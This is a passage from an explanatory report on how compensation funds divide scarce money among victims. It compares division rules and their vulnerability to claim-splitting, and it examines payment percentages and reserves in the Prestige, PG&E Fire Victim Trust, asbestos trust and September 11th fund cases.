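The choice of formula narrows once claimants can change how many awards they hold. Suppose the hotel divides itself into two companies, each with an award of 90. The fund now has four claimants, with awards of 30, 90, 90 and 90, and each gets 30 under the equal awards rule. The hotel's owners get 60 instead of 45, and the extra 15 comes from the fisherman. If they split the hotel into six companies with awards of 30 each, eight claimants share the fund equally. The owners get 90, and the trader and the fisherman get 15 each.

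Under the proportional rule, splitting doesn't help. Each of the two companies gets 40 per cent of 90, which is 36, and together they get the same 72 as before.

Equal losses has the opposite problem, because it rewards merging claims. Separately, the trader gets 0 and the fisherman gets 15. If they combine their awards into a single claim of 120, that claim and the hotel's each lose 90, so the pair gets 30. Under the Talmud rule, whether claimants gain by splitting or merging depends on how much money the fund has. In this example it holds less than half of what it owes, so splitting can help, and the hotel's two companies would together get 70 instead of 60.

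O'Neill proved that the proportional rule is the only one under which claimants never gain by merging or splitting their claims, given a few mild conditions. According to Zumer and colleagues, the rule must treat equals equally, be continuous and pay out all the money, and people with no award must not affect what others receive. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, studied a related trick, in which group members transfer parts of their awards to each other. Under equal awards, the hotel could sign over 30 of its award to the trader. Everyone would then get 40, so the two together would get 80 instead of 75.

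How much claim-splitting matters depends on who the claimants are. A company can divide its claim among subsidiaries, which an injured person can't do. A fund that can check identities and count related companies as one claimant loses little by using a rule that rewards splitting.

Another property protects people whose awards are too small to have caused the shortage. If every award larger than the trader's 30 were cut to 30, the total would be 90, which the fund's 120 would cover, so the trader should be paid in full. The fisherman does not qualify, because cutting the hotel's award to 90 still leaves a total of 210. Thomson reports that only the equal awards rule has both this property and a second one. If the fund announces payments and then finds that it has less money, treating the announced payments as the new awards gives the same result as starting again from the original ones.

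Yin, Calleja and Izquierdo Aznar, in *Claims manipulations discriminate between egalitarian rules*, derive equal awards differently, by combining a strong ban on gains from merging with contraction independence. Contraction independence means that lowering an award leaves the payments unchanged if they are still possible. Suppose an expert lowers the hotel's award from 180 to 60. Equal awards would still pay 30, 45 and 45, while the proportional rule would raise the trader's payment from 12 to 20. A fund that uses equal awards therefore has less reason to argue over the exact size of the largest awards, which can be the most expensive to value.

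The Talmud rule is the only consistent rule that guarantees each claimant a minimum and gives the same result whether the fund divides the money or the shortfall. The minimum is the smaller of the claimant's award and the whole fund, divided by the number of claimants, so the trader gets at least 10. The proportional rule does not guarantee this minimum. If the hotel's award were 1,000 instead of 180, the trader would get about 3.

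### Inflated claims and the cost of proof

All these results treat the awards as already known, but victims decide how much to claim, and under most rules a larger claim brings more money. Zumer and colleagues add a cost for every dollar claimed, which is at least as high for false dollars as for true ones because of penalties. Honest claiming then requires that the added payment always cover the cost of proving a real loss and never exceed the cost of claiming a false one.

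The proportional rule does badly on this test. In the example, the last dollar of the hotel's claim adds about 16 cents to its payment, while an extra dollar claimed by the trader adds about 36 cents. If proving a true dollar costs 20 cents and proving a false one costs 30, the hotel does better by claiming less than it lost, and the trader by exaggerating. Zumer and colleagues prove that the proportional rule guarantees honesty in every case only if proving a true dollar is free and proving a false one costs at least a dollar. The same is true of equal awards, and of equal losses with three or more claimants.

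The recommended rule resembles the Talmud rule, but its switching point is 1/N of each award instead of half, where N is the number of claimants. It keeps claimants honest if claiming a true dollar costs them at most 1/N of a dollar and claiming a false one costs at least 1 − 1/N. With three claimants, those limits are about 33 and 67 cents, which a court might be able to achieve. With a million claimants, proof must again be almost free, and the penalty for lying must be almost a dollar for each false dollar claimed. The recommendation is therefore useful for small bankruptcies but makes almost no difference to a mass-claims body.

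### Formulas that work in rounds

A fund can follow most of these rules without calculating λ, by choosing what to pay in each round. Suppose it pays 15 in each round to everyone who still has an unpaid balance. After two rounds each claimant has 30, and the trader's award is fully paid. The third round uses the remaining 30 to pay 15 each to the fisherman and the hotel. The final payments are 30, 45 and 45, the same as under equal awards.

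If money keeps arriving, as it did at the UN Compensation Commission, paying claimants in equal rounds affects only how long each one waits for the full award.

Paying everyone the same percentage in each round produces the proportional rule. To reach equal losses, a fund would pay down the largest unpaid balance first. The hotel would get the first 90, which would reduce its unpaid balance to the same amount as the fisherman's. The two would then split the remaining 30 equally, leaving the hotel with 105 in total and the fisherman with 15.

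From the second round on, the fund must decide whether to apply its formula to the original awards or to the unpaid balances. Suppose 60 arrives this year and 60 next year. If the fund applies equal awards to the original awards both times, the trader gets 20 each year, which is 10 too much in total. The proportional rule pays 6, 18 and 36 each year, and these payments add up to the right totals. According to Thomson, it is the only rule that always gives the right totals when applied to the original awards each time.

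If the fund calculates each round from unpaid balances, equal awards and equal losses also give the same totals in two rounds as in one, but the Talmud rule doesn't. It would divide the first 60 into 15, 22.5 and 22.5, and the second into 7.5, 26.25 and 26.25. The trader would end up with 22.5 instead of 15, only because the money came in two parts. That makes the Talmud rule a poor choice for a fund with irregular income, since the fund's managers could change people's totals by changing the number of rounds.

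In *Priority Rules and Other Asymmetric Rationing Methods*, Moulin (2000) looked for consistent rules that give the same payments whether the fund reaches its final amount at once or in steps, upwards or downwards. He also required that doubling the money and all the awards doubles the payments. Only three rules that treat equals equally meet these conditions: proportional, equal awards and equal losses. The other rules he found sort claimants into priority classes and apply a formula within each class.

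### Priority classes with a formula inside

A fund can combine priority with a formula by ranking its claimants in classes. The first class gets its total awards or all the money, whichever is smaller, and the chosen formula divides that amount among its members. The next class does the same with what remains. Suppose the trader is alone in the first class and the other two are in the second. The trader gets the full 30, which leaves 90 to cover the other two awards, which total 270. Under the proportional rule, the fisherman gets 30 and the hotel 60. Under the equal awards rule, they get 45 each.

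Bankruptcy law in many countries sorts claims into priority classes and pays pro rata within each class. *Priority and Proportionality in Bankruptcy* (Flores-Szwagrzak, García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar, 2020) identifies properties that lead to this combination. They include continuity and consistency between pairs of claimants. Merging two funds that face the same awards must also leave everyone's total unchanged, as long as everyone gets something from each fund. A matching condition applies when everyone loses something.

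With only two claimants, these conditions mean that either the claimants share pro rata or one is paid in full before the other gets anything. Consistency then links all the pairs into a single ranking of classes. The result doesn't show who belongs in which class. Flores-Szwagrzak and colleagues point out that priority depends on characteristics of the claimants outside the model.

Ranking people by characteristics such as type of harm, with injury paid before property damage, avoids the jumps in payment that come from ranking by award size. Giving priority to awards below a fixed limit would bring the jumps back, because an award just over the limit could get far less than one just under it.

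A fund that wants to favour small awards can instead pay the first part of every award in full and divide the remaining money pro rata. Paying the first 20 of each award uses 60. The unpaid balances are 10, 70 and 160, and the remaining 60 covers a quarter of each, so the totals are 22.5, 37.5 and 60. The trader gets 75 per cent of the award, compared with 40 per cent under the plain proportional rule, and nobody's payment jumps when an award crosses a limit. Thomson's results show that this method is consistent if the first part is the same fixed sum for everyone, but may not be if the sum varies with the people in the group.

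### What the theory leaves out

The formulas don't measure need. A trader with no savings and a hotel chain get the same payment if they have the same award. Favouring small awards is only a rough way of helping poor people, because a tourist who lost a camera has a smaller award than a farmer who lost everything. Some economists have added a measure of well-being to the model. Thomson describes work by Juan Moreno-Ternero and John Roemer, who require that no claimant both receive more money than another and end up better off. A fund that adopted this condition would have to find out how well off each claimant was, which is slow and intrusive when there are a million claimants.

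The basic model also assumes that every award is known exactly. Suppose experts can say only that the fisherman's award will be between 60 and 120. The awards then total between 270 and 330, and the pro rata share is between about 44 and 36 per cent. The trader, whose own award nobody disputes, could get between 10.9 and 13.3. Researchers have developed versions of the rules for awards given as ranges, but a fund that has to pay now must still choose a single figure.

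Finally, the formulas require a complete list of claimants before the division begins. Consistency covers claimants who leave with their money, but not those who arrive after the fund has paid. Suppose the fund has paid 12 to the trader, 36 to the fisherman and 72 to the hotel when a fourth victim appears with an award of 100. Awards now total 400, so everyone's share should have been 30 per cent, and the newcomer should get 30. Because the fund is empty, correcting the division would mean recovering 3 from the trader, 9 from the fisherman and 18 from the hotel.

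## How is a percentage set before the total of claims is known?

A fund that may still face new claims can start with a percentage it could afford to pay everyone who might claim, and raise it later. Victims then wait for money the fund already holds, but money paid out too early is hard to recover, as the UN Compensation Commission found.

### The calculation

payment percentage = (money − reserve) / highest plausible total of awards

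The highest plausible total includes the claims already filed and those that victims may still file, and it allows for the chance that courts will value them generously. The reserve is for claims that even this estimate misses. A manager who counts the same possible claims in both the total and the reserve will set the percentage lower than necessary. The IOPC Funds include their usual margin of 5 to 10 per cent in the total.

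Suppose a fund has 100 million euros. Its manager keeps 10 million in reserve and estimates the highest plausible total of awards at 200 million, so the fund starts by paying 90/200, or 45 per cent, of each award. After two years it has approved awards of 120 million and paid 54 million on them. Few new claims are arriving, so the manager lowers the highest plausible total to 160 million and the reserve to 4 million. The percentage rises to 96/160, or 60 per cent. Topping up the people who have already received 45 per cent costs 18 million, and paying 60 per cent of the remaining 40 million in awards would cost 24 million. If awards end at exactly 160 million, the fund can release its reserve and bring everyone to 62.5 per cent.

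Suppose awards reach 250 million instead. Everyone's fair share would have been 40 per cent. But the fund has already paid 45 per cent on the first 120 million, so it has 46 million left for the remaining 130 million of awards. The later victims get about 35 per cent.

A first percentage that is too low delays part of a victim's payment, while one that is too high permanently reduces what later victims receive. On an award of 100,000 euros, a victim who waits two years for the 15-point top-up loses about 860 euros in present value, at an interest rate of 3 per cent a year. A later victim who gets 35 per cent instead of 40 loses about 4,600 euros. A low first percentage is therefore better if the top-up comes reasonably soon, but after about twelve years the loss from waiting is as large as the later victim's. If the percentage is based on the highest plausible total of claims, that total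 will usually prove too high, so victims will often wait for a top-up and overpayment should be rare.

### The Prestige

The tanker *Prestige* broke up and sank off Spain in November 2002, and its oil also reached France and Portugal. The treaty limit for one spill was then 135 million special drawing rights, or 171.5 million euros. In May 2003 the 1992 Fund's Executive Committee decided to pay 15 per cent of each loss, as assessed by experts for the Fund and the shipowner's insurer, according to IOPC Funds (2018). At that rate, 171.5 million euros could cover payments on assessed losses of up to about 1.14 billion euros.

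France's environment minister condemned the decision on television as premature, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Prestige payments limited*. The objection was reasonable, since nobody could know the total of claims six months after the spill. But the limit on compensation was so low that a better estimate would hardly have helped. Even if awards had come to 800 million euros, the Fund could have paid only 21 per cent of them.

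The Fund could also pay more without taking all the risk. Spain's government filed a claim in October 2003, and the Fund's experts might accept only part of it. The committee let the Fund pay 15 per cent of the whole claim if a bank or similar institution guaranteed the payment on the part the experts had not accepted. IOPC Funds' *Decision ID* (2003) specifies that the guarantee could not come from the Spanish state. If Spain had claimed 100 million and the experts had accepted 40 million, the Fund would have paid 6 million outright and another 9 million against the guarantee.

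Spain's government issued decrees that provided money to compensate most Spanish victims in full, so Spanish taxpayers covered the losses that the 15 per cent payments did not. Portugal's government had claimed 4.3 million euros for cleaning and protecting its coast. By 2016 it had received 328,488 euros, and it would get more only if the committee raised the percentage unconditionally, according to IOPC Funds (2016).

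Spain's Supreme Court ruled in January 2016 that the captain of the Prestige was criminally liable and that the shipowner could not limit its liability. It held the insurer liable up to its policy limit of 1 billion dollars, and the Fund only up to the treaty limit. A court in La Coruña set the amounts in November 2017. It accepted a state insurance body's valuation of the Spanish state's loss at 811 million euros and added other losses, for a total of 1.573 billion euros, according to Consorseguros' *Environmental liability the sinking of the vessel Prestige*. The Supreme Court upheld this valuation in December 2018, rejecting those of the Fund and the court's own appraisers, and added 43 million euros in value added tax. Insurance Journal's *Spain Supreme Court Orders $1.7B Compensation for 2002 Prestige Oil Spill* (2018) reported that the captain and the insurer had to pay Spain, France,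 the Galicia region and 269 other companies, communities and individuals.

The judgment greatly increased what the victims were owed but added nothing to the Fund's money. According to IOPC Funds (2019), the Fund then sent the court a list of payments at 15.22 per cent, a rate calculated from the court's awards and the money available. That percentage implies awards of about 1.13 billion euros. The court's total was larger, probably because the treaty excludes some losses that the captain and insurer had to cover, such as irreparable damage to nature.

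The first percentage was therefore almost exactly right. On an award of 100,000 euros, the difference between 15 and 15.22 per cent is 220 euros. According to IOPC Funds (2022), the insurer paid 22.8 million euros into court and the Fund paid 147.9 million. The court was still distributing the money twenty years after the spill.

A higher limit would have helped these victims far more than a better forecast. With the 750 million special drawing rights now available in countries that have joined the supplementary fund, they would have received about 85 per cent of the same awards, at the exchange rate used for the *Prestige*. After the *Erika* spill off France in 1999, where the shortage was milder, the Fund raised payments from 80 to 100 per cent once it was more certain of the total, according to *Fund agrees to pay 100% of Erika claims* in Liability Risk and Insurance.

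### The Princess Empress

The Funds' governing bodies did not set or change a payment percentage for any spill at their November 2025 meeting. One of their decisions concerned the *Princess Empress*, a tanker whose sinking in the Philippines in 2023 disrupted fishing and tourism. Claims centred on the fishing industry came to about 3.88 billion pesos (roughly 66 million dollars). The Fund and the insurer had approved assessments for 38,930 claims, paid 34,063 and rejected 3,512, according to IOPC Funds (2025).

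These claims are well below the 1992 Fund's limit of about 284 million dollars, so the Fund does not need to cut payments. But it still needs enough cash when claims fall due, so the Assembly decided to collect another 5 million pounds from the companies that finance the Fund, payable by 1 March 2026.

The final total was still unknown. The Philippine coast guard, the fisheries bureau and several municipalities had recently filed claims, according to the IOPC Funds (2025) record of the meeting. But late claims would have to be more than three times the 66 million dollars to reach the limit. Below the limit, oil companies pay the difference if the estimate is too low, because the Fund can ask them for more money.

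Litigation can keep the total uncertain for much longer. The tanker *Agia Zoni II* sank off Greece in 2017. By the November 2025 meeting, an appeal court in Piraeus had issued a judgment of more than 1,000 pages on the claims. The court suspended a clean-up contractor's claims until a criminal court rules on the criminal charges against the contractor. The Fund expects the claims to remain uncertain until the Greek Supreme Court gives its final decision.

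### The PG&E Fire Victim Trust

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, went bankrupt in 2019 over wildfires that included the 2018 Camp Fire. The bankruptcy plan created the Fire Victim Trust in July 2020, with 13.5 billion dollars intended for the victims. PG&E funded the trust partly in cash and partly with about 477 million of its own shares, which had to be worth about 14 dollars each for the trust to reach 13.5 billion. They were trading at around 10 dollars in mid-2021, according to United Policyholders' *After years of deadly fires PG&E again vows to do better*.

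These figures imply that the shares were supposed to provide 6.7 billion dollars, about half of the total. Each one-dollar change in the share price changed the trust's assets by 477 million dollars, or about 2.4 per cent of the 19.57 billion it eventually awarded. Before running costs and any other income, the trust could pay 69 per cent of those awards at 14 dollars a share and 59 per cent at 10 dollars.

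The trust knew early on how many people had filed claims. According to United Policyholders' *Fire Victim Trust to Begin Making First Pro Rata Payments* (2021), 71,394 victims had filed by the February 2021 deadline. The final count was only a few hundred higher. The trust did not yet know how much their losses were worth or what its shares would sell for.

The trust paid everyone the same percentage of their award and raised that percentage five times. The costs below are calculated from the final total of awards.

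| Effective date | Payment percentage | Cost of paying everyone (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 30 | 5.9 |
| February 2022 | 45 | 8.8 |
| January 2023 (announced) | 60 | 11.7 |
| April 2024 | 66 | 12.9 |
| October 2024 | 70 | 13.7 |
| October 2026 | 71.25 | 13.9 |

The first percentage was cautious. The settlement included about 6.8 billion dollars in cash, enough to pay everyone 30 per cent even if the shares had become worthless. The second percentage was still fairly safe, since the trust could pay it by selling its shares for an average of a little over 4 dollars each. To pay 60 per cent, the trust needed about 10 dollars a share, so it depended heavily on the share price.

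In the Fire Victim Trust's *Increased Pro Rata Payment Percentage* (2022), John Trotter, the first trustee, attributed the rise to 45 per cent to better data on claims and more cash. The trust sold its last shares in December 2023. According to the Fire Victim Trust (2024), the sale brought in 1.2 billion dollars, and the next trustee, Cathy Yanni, raised the percentage to 66, by which time 97 per cent of claims were final.

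The last increase came from a settlement with Davey Tree Services, which the trust had pursued over the fires. By 30 September 2026 the trust had paid 13.72 billion dollars, and Yanni scheduled the final payment of 1.25 per cent for 14 October, according to the Fire Victim Trust (2026). Victims will not receive the remaining 28.75 per cent, about 5.6 billion dollars.

Many had expected full payment. Yanni said that this was never realistic and that "in bankruptcy, no one gets 100%", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. But PG&E gave insurance companies and California governments better terms, paying their settlements entirely in cash.

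A bankrupt company may be unable to raise all the cash it owes, and without shares the victims might have been offered less. Waiting to sell the shares also left the trust with more money. Its assets eventually passed $14 billion, and it would have had about $11.6 billion if it had sold all its shares at $10 each, though some of the increase came from settlements with other companies. But the share price could easily have fallen. Another big fire blamed on PG&E would have reduced the value of the victims' compensation while creating new victims. Insurance companies were better able to take that risk than people rebuilding their homes.

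In the first months, the slow review of claims was probably a bigger problem than the low percentage. Someone with an approved award of $200,000 got $60,000 and had to wait for more, while someone still awaiting a decision usually got nothing. The trust made preliminary payments of up to $25,000 to people in particular hardship. These payments accounted for about two-thirds of the first $141.3 million it paid out, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Payments To PG&E Wildfire Victims Up To $141M, But Process Moving Slow*. By then, fewer than 200 victims had received a payment based on the size of their claim.

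### Terrorism insurance in the United States

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers largely stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Under its programme, which has never been used, the federal government shares insurers' losses if the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism and losses reach a set threshold.

The U.S. Terrorism Risk Insurance Program covers at most 100 billion dollars of insured losses in a calendar year. Above that, the government pays nothing more, and neither does an insurer that has already paid its deductible, the part of its losses it must bear alone. The businesses that bought the insurance therefore receive less than their policies would otherwise have paid. Under U.S. Treasury rules (2024), the department sets the share that insurers pay, called the "pro rata loss percentage". Paying that share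 settles the insurer's debt, so the customer cannot demand the rest later.

The Treasury has 15 days after certifying an attack to tell Congress whether it expects losses above the limit. To set the percentage, it uses the insurance industry's estimates and can demand figures from individual insurers. It also has to consider how reliable the estimates are and how likely they are to rise. If it cannot set a percentage yet, it has two options:

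- It can stop payments for up to two weeks. The percentage it then sets applies from the start of the pause.
- It can set an interim percentage, deliberately low, so that insurers can start making partial payments. The proper percentage later replaces it, from the same starting date.

Suppose the Treasury expects losses of 150 billion dollars, and insurers have already settled 10 billion in full. Those customers keep their money. That leaves 90 billion for the other 140 billion in losses, so the percentage is about 64. If losses turn out to be only 120 billion, the Treasury can raise the percentage to about 82 and allow insurers to top up earlier payments.

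If losses instead reach 200 billion after insurers have paid 64 per cent on another 70 billion, only 45 billion remains for the 120 billion of losses still unpaid. The remaining customers get 37.5 per cent, because the rules let people keep what they received before the percentage fell. A shop whose insurer settled in the first week could be paid in full while a similar shop next door gets little more than a third of its loss.

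A customer's payment also depends on the choice of insurer, because an insurer that has not reached its deductible remains liable up to that amount. If its deductible is 2 billion dollars and its losses are 1.5 billion, it has to pay its customers in full whatever percentage the Treasury sets. This breaks the rule that equal awards get equal payments, although it makes more money available to victims overall.

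Congress has not finished renewing the programme, which expires at the end of 2027. The House of Representatives passed an extension to 2034 in June 2026, and the Senate passed its own on 28 September, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*. Rosanes (2026), in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, reported that the two bills set different thresholds, so the chambers still had to agree on one text.

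### Who bears a wrong estimate

The fund with 100 million euros paid 45 per cent on the first 120 million of awards, and then awards rose to 250 million. The table compares what each safeguard would have done.

| Safeguard | Early victims get | Later victims get | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early victims keep what they have, as in the terrorism rules | 45% | 35% | Later victims |
| A bank guarantees the early payments, as with Spain's claim | 40%, after repaying 6 million euros | 40% | Early victims, who must repay |
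| The fund collects more money, as after the *Princess Empress* spill | 45% | 45% | Contributors, who pay another 12.5 million euros |
| The fund starts at 35 per cent, as a more cautious trustee might | 40%, in two payments | 40% | Early victims, who wait for part of their money |

Collecting more money protects victims best, but only while the contributors can pay and the fund is below its limit. A guarantee allows large early payments without putting later victims at risk. This suits a government, which can persuade a bank to back the guarantee, but few fishermen could do that.

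Most funds therefore start with a low percentage. This hurts early victims, but a fund can reduce the harm by reviewing the percentage often and raising it as soon as the figures allow. The Fire Victim Trust did this reasonably well, raising its percentage four times in less than four years. Small hardship payments also help, because they reach the people least able to wait and use little of the money. If people with awards totaling $1 million each need $5,000 at once, paying that sum to twenty of them costs only $100,000.

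A filing deadline helps even more, because the fund then knows how many claims it has to value. But a deadline is fair only to people who already know they have been harmed, since someone who falls ill twenty years later could not have met it.

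## How is money kept for victims whose injuries appear later?

Two people who breathe the same asbestos dust in a shipyard can fall ill twenty years apart. Asbestos can cause lung cancer, scarring of the lungs and mesothelioma, a cancer of the membrane around the internal organs. These are latent injuries, meaning they appear only years after their cause. A fund that pays claims in the order they are filed may have nothing left for people who fall ill later.

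### The Manville trust

The Johns-Manville Corporation was the largest American producer of asbestos products when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982. It faced about 16,500 lawsuits, with more than 400 new ones filed each month. The bankruptcy plan moved its asbestos debts to the Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust. *Resolving Asbestos Claims* (Smith, 1990) is an account of the trust's early years by its executive director. The trust opened on 28 November 1988 with instructions to pay every claim in full, first come, first served. The plan also required the trustees to preserve money for people who had not yet filed, but it gave them no way to hold any back.

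Time's *Your Check Is Not in the Mail* reports that officials expected 100,000 claims averaging 25,000 dollars each, or 2.5 billion dollars in total. RAND, an American research institute, estimates in *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts* (2010) that the trust started with the same amount, so the plan left no margin for error. Much of the money was also in Manville shares and bonds that the trust could not freely sell. In October 1988 Aaron Simon, a lawyer with 800 asbestos clients, called the trust "a fund everyone knows will run out of money", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Manville pulling out of the asbestos quagmire*.

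In its first year the trust paid over 600 million dollars to fewer than 15,000 people, all of whom had sued before the bankruptcy. Smith defends these payments because many recipients were severely ill, they had waited six to twelve years, and the plan required full payment. But in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act* (2005), Lederer, the trust's later finance chief, puts its total funding at only about 2.2 billion dollars. The first-year payments therefore gave more than a quarter of the trust's funding to about 2 per cent of the claimants whose cases it had resolved by 2005.

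More than 100,000 claims arrived within twelve months, and the first 24,000 payments averaged 43,500 dollars. The queue also broke down, because claimants could sue after waiting 120 days and the trust could settle cases with trial dates out of turn. Many sued to move up the queue, which favoured people with quick lawyers and added legal costs.

In early 1990 the trust began offering 40 per cent of each settlement at once and the other 60 per cent over five years. But the trust ran out of cash, and in August Judge Jack Weinstein froze all payments except in emergency health cases, according to the Bangor Daily News. The trust had said it would not pay new claims until well into the 21st century. The freeze lasted until 1995, with exceptions for urgent illness and financial hardship.

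When payments resumed, everyone got 10 per cent of their award. The managing trustee, Robert Falise, hoped to raise the percentage when more was known about future claims, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Instead, the trust halved it to 5 per cent in 2001, after another surge of claims. By 2010 it had risen to 7.5 per cent. A victim awarded 40,000 dollars would have received the full amount in 1989, 4,000 in the late 1990s, 2,000 in 2001 and 3,000 in 2010. The trust had paid over 5 billion dollars to more than a million claimants by 2026, according to the law firm Motley Rice, or an average of roughly 5,000 dollars each.

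### What the forecasters got wrong

In 1983 the researcher Alexander Walker forecast that 45,000 people would file claims against Manville by 2009, with an upper bound of 120,000. By September 2005 the trust had received more than 690,000 claims. Walker's forecast for cancer claims was much more accurate than his forecast for the total. Most of the extra claims came from people with milder conditions, many of whom learned they were ill through mass screenings that law firms organised. Walker had warned that the total could pass 600,000 if people with minimal changes on their X-rays filed in large numbers, but he left this possibility out of his main range.

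Lederer compared three later forecasts with the claims that had arrived by 2005.

| Year of forecast | Cancer claims compared with forecast | Other claims compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 77% above | 163% above |
| 1997 | 40% above | 12% above |
| 2001 | 8% below | 22% below |

Cancer claims are easier to predict than claims for slight scarring, because the number of cancers depends on how much asbestos people breathed decades ago. Whether someone with slight scarring files a claim depends more on screening, the rules of proof and the money on offer. The trust tightened its rules for some diseases in 2002, and claims rose sharply before the October 2003 deadline for filing under the old rules, then fell steeply.

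In 2001 the trustees' experts gave them eight projections, ranging from 748,000 to 2.7 million further claims by 2049. The average was 1.4 million, but the experts gave the projection closest to it only a 17 per cent chance. If 5 per cent was the right payment for the average, the trust could have paid about 9.5 per cent under the lowest projection and 2.6 per cent under the highest, assuming the same mix of diseases.

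### Section 524(g)

In 1994 Congress wrote a version of the repaired Manville plan into section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code. A company that funds a trust under this section gets a court order that permanently protects it from asbestos lawsuits. The order also binds people who are not yet ill, who lose the right to sue before they know they have a reason to. The trust must therefore value and pay present and future claims in substantially the same way.

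The court has to appoint a representative for these unknown victims. In the trusts RAND studied, the trustees need the consent of both this representative and a committee for current claimants to change the payment percentage. The committee often consists of lawyers from the firms with the most claimants. Their clients want money now, while the representative wants enough left for later victims.

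The trustees hire experts to forecast claims, then set a percentage much as an oil-spill fund does, except that the money may have to last for decades. When the Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust (2023) cut its percentage, it considered the number, timing and value of future claims, how easily it could sell its assets, and its future income and expenses.

Many trusts also limit how much they pay out each year. If approved claims exceed the limit, the people left unpaid are paid first the next year. The limit protects the trust when a forecast fails, because a surge of claims cannot use up its money before the trustees can lower the payment percentage. Some trusts divide the limit by severity. The Kaiser Aluminum trust, for example, sets aside 70 per cent of it for people with cancer or severe asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs.

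Future victims have the least power while the company and its creditors are still negotiating the trust. At least 75 per cent of current claimants must vote for the plan, but future victims and their representative have no vote. Some companies negotiate the whole plan before filing for bankruptcy, when the court has not yet appointed a representative. Combustion Engineering, an American manufacturer, paid many existing claimants most of their money before filing and left each with a small unpaid balance, which entitled them to vote on the plan. A federal appeals court overturned the plan's approval in 2004, partly because the plan might not treat later victims fairly.

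RAND found that trusts' payment percentages ranged from 1.1 to 100 in 2010, with a median of 25. Victims can claim from the trust of every company whose products harmed them, so a low percentage at one trust does not show what a person gets in total. By 2011, 60 trusts had been set up with about $37 billion, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011).

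More recent figures also vary widely. The Celotex Asbestos Trust still pays 7 per cent. The trust for ACandS, an insulation contractor, cut its rate from 4 to 3.2 per cent in September 2024, according to *ACandS Asbestos Settlement Trust Lowers Payout*. It kept the old rate for people who had already returned their signed papers, so someone who returned them a few days later could receive 800 dollars less on a claim valued at 100,000. Other trusts have raised their percentages, including the Thorpe Insulation trust, which went from 51.8 to 58.6.

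### The September 11th fund

The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF) pays people who became ill after exposure at the sites of the 2001 attacks. Until 2019 it paid awards in full from a budget Congress had fixed at $7.375 billion. By February 2019 it had awarded nearly $5 billion on about 21,000 claims, according to the VCF (2019). About $2 billion remained for more than 19,000 undecided claims and amendments, and for any others filed before the December 2020 deadline.

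The VCF's *Seventh Annual Status Report and Third Annual Reassessment of Policies and Procedures* (2019) sets out the forecast. Officials projected how many people would be enrolled by the deadline in the federal health programme for those exposed to the attacks. They left out members with only psychological conditions, which the fund does not cover, and arrived at 100,444 people. From past experience, they expected about 90 per cent to register with the fund and 57 per cent of those to file a claim, for a total of 51,947 claims.

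But 47,351 people had already filed. The method therefore predicted fewer than 4,600 new claims in almost two years, although the fund had recently been getting 728 a month. Officials called this unrealistic and projected the monthly rate forward instead. They then subtracted about 5,200 claims that they thought people had filed early, which brought the expected total to 58,897, up from 39,303 a year before.

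People filed early largely because the fund itself had warned in October 2018 that money might run short. It then received 8,108 claims in four months, compared with about 2,900 at the earlier rate. Fund officials estimated that they needed another $5 billion to pay pending and expected claims, according to NY1's *9/11 fund running out of money for those with illnesses* (2019).

From 25 February 2019, the fund cut awards by 50 per cent for claims submitted by 1 February and by 70 per cent for later ones. It did not cut medical or burial expenses, or the standard sums for a death. Three people with the same cancer, each with an award of 200,000 dollars excluding those items and before any cut, could receive 200,000, 100,000 or 60,000 dollars, depending on when they filed and when the fund reached their case.

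The advocacy group 911 Health Watch called the cuts devastating for people who had waited years for help. Rupa Bhattacharyya, the official in charge, agreed that it was "horribly unfair" to pay later claimants less, according to Gothamist's *'Horribly Unfair'*. She defended the cuts by saying she "could not abide a plan" that left some people with nothing, according to the Associated Press' *9/11 fund running out of money for those with illnesses* (2019).

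This is a good reason for cutting awards, but it does not explain why later claimants should lose more than those already waiting. The fund had said in October that any cuts would spare pending claims, and many people had filed because of that. The smaller cut for pending claims partly honoured the promise. But someone diagnosed with cancer in March could not have filed by 1 February. A single rate between 30 and 50 per cent would have treated the two groups alike.

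Congress covered the shortfall with more money. The House passed a bill on 12 July 2019 to provide "such sums as may be necessary", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*. The law enacted that month funds the programme until 2092, according to *September 11 Victim Compensation Fund Gets Long-Term Authorization*, and allowed people whose awards had been cut to receive the rest.

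The VCF (2026) reports that awards had reached 17.5 billion dollars by March 2026. It also reports that new claims rose from an average of 700 a month in 2024 to 900 a month in 2025, more than two decades after the attacks. If Congress had extended the deadline but kept the old budget, the fund could have paid no more than 42 per cent of the total awarded.

### The same injury now and in ten years

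Suppose a fund has $100 million. A thousand people are ill now, each with an award of $100,000, and another thousand will get the same illness in ten years. Without a reserve, the fund pays the first group in full and has nothing left for the second.

To pay both groups the same share, the fund has to hold money back and invest it. Let p be the share, and suppose that investments earn 3 per cent a year and awards do not rise. In millions of dollars:

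100p + 100p / 1.03^10 = 100

This gives a p of about 57.3 per cent. The fund pays 57.3 million now, and the remaining 42.7 million grows to 57.3 million by the time the second group is paid. If awards also rise by 3 per cent a year, for example because of medical costs, the increase cancels out the investment gain and each group gets 50 per cent of its awards.

The table shows what happens if the fund expects a thousand later victims and that forecast is right or wrong. Payments are in dollars per person.

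| Later victims | Without a reserve: first group | Without a reserve: later group | With a reserve: first group | With a reserve: later group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | – | 57,300 now, 42,700 after ten years | – |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0 | 57,300 now, 19,100 after ten years | 76,400 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 57,300 | 57,300 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 57,300 | 28,700 |

If twice as many people fall ill later as the fund expected, each still gets half as much as a victim in the first group, instead of nothing. If nobody else falls ill, the first group eventually gets the full award, but the delayed 42,700 dollars is worth only about 31,800 dollars at the start.

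### People who are dying now

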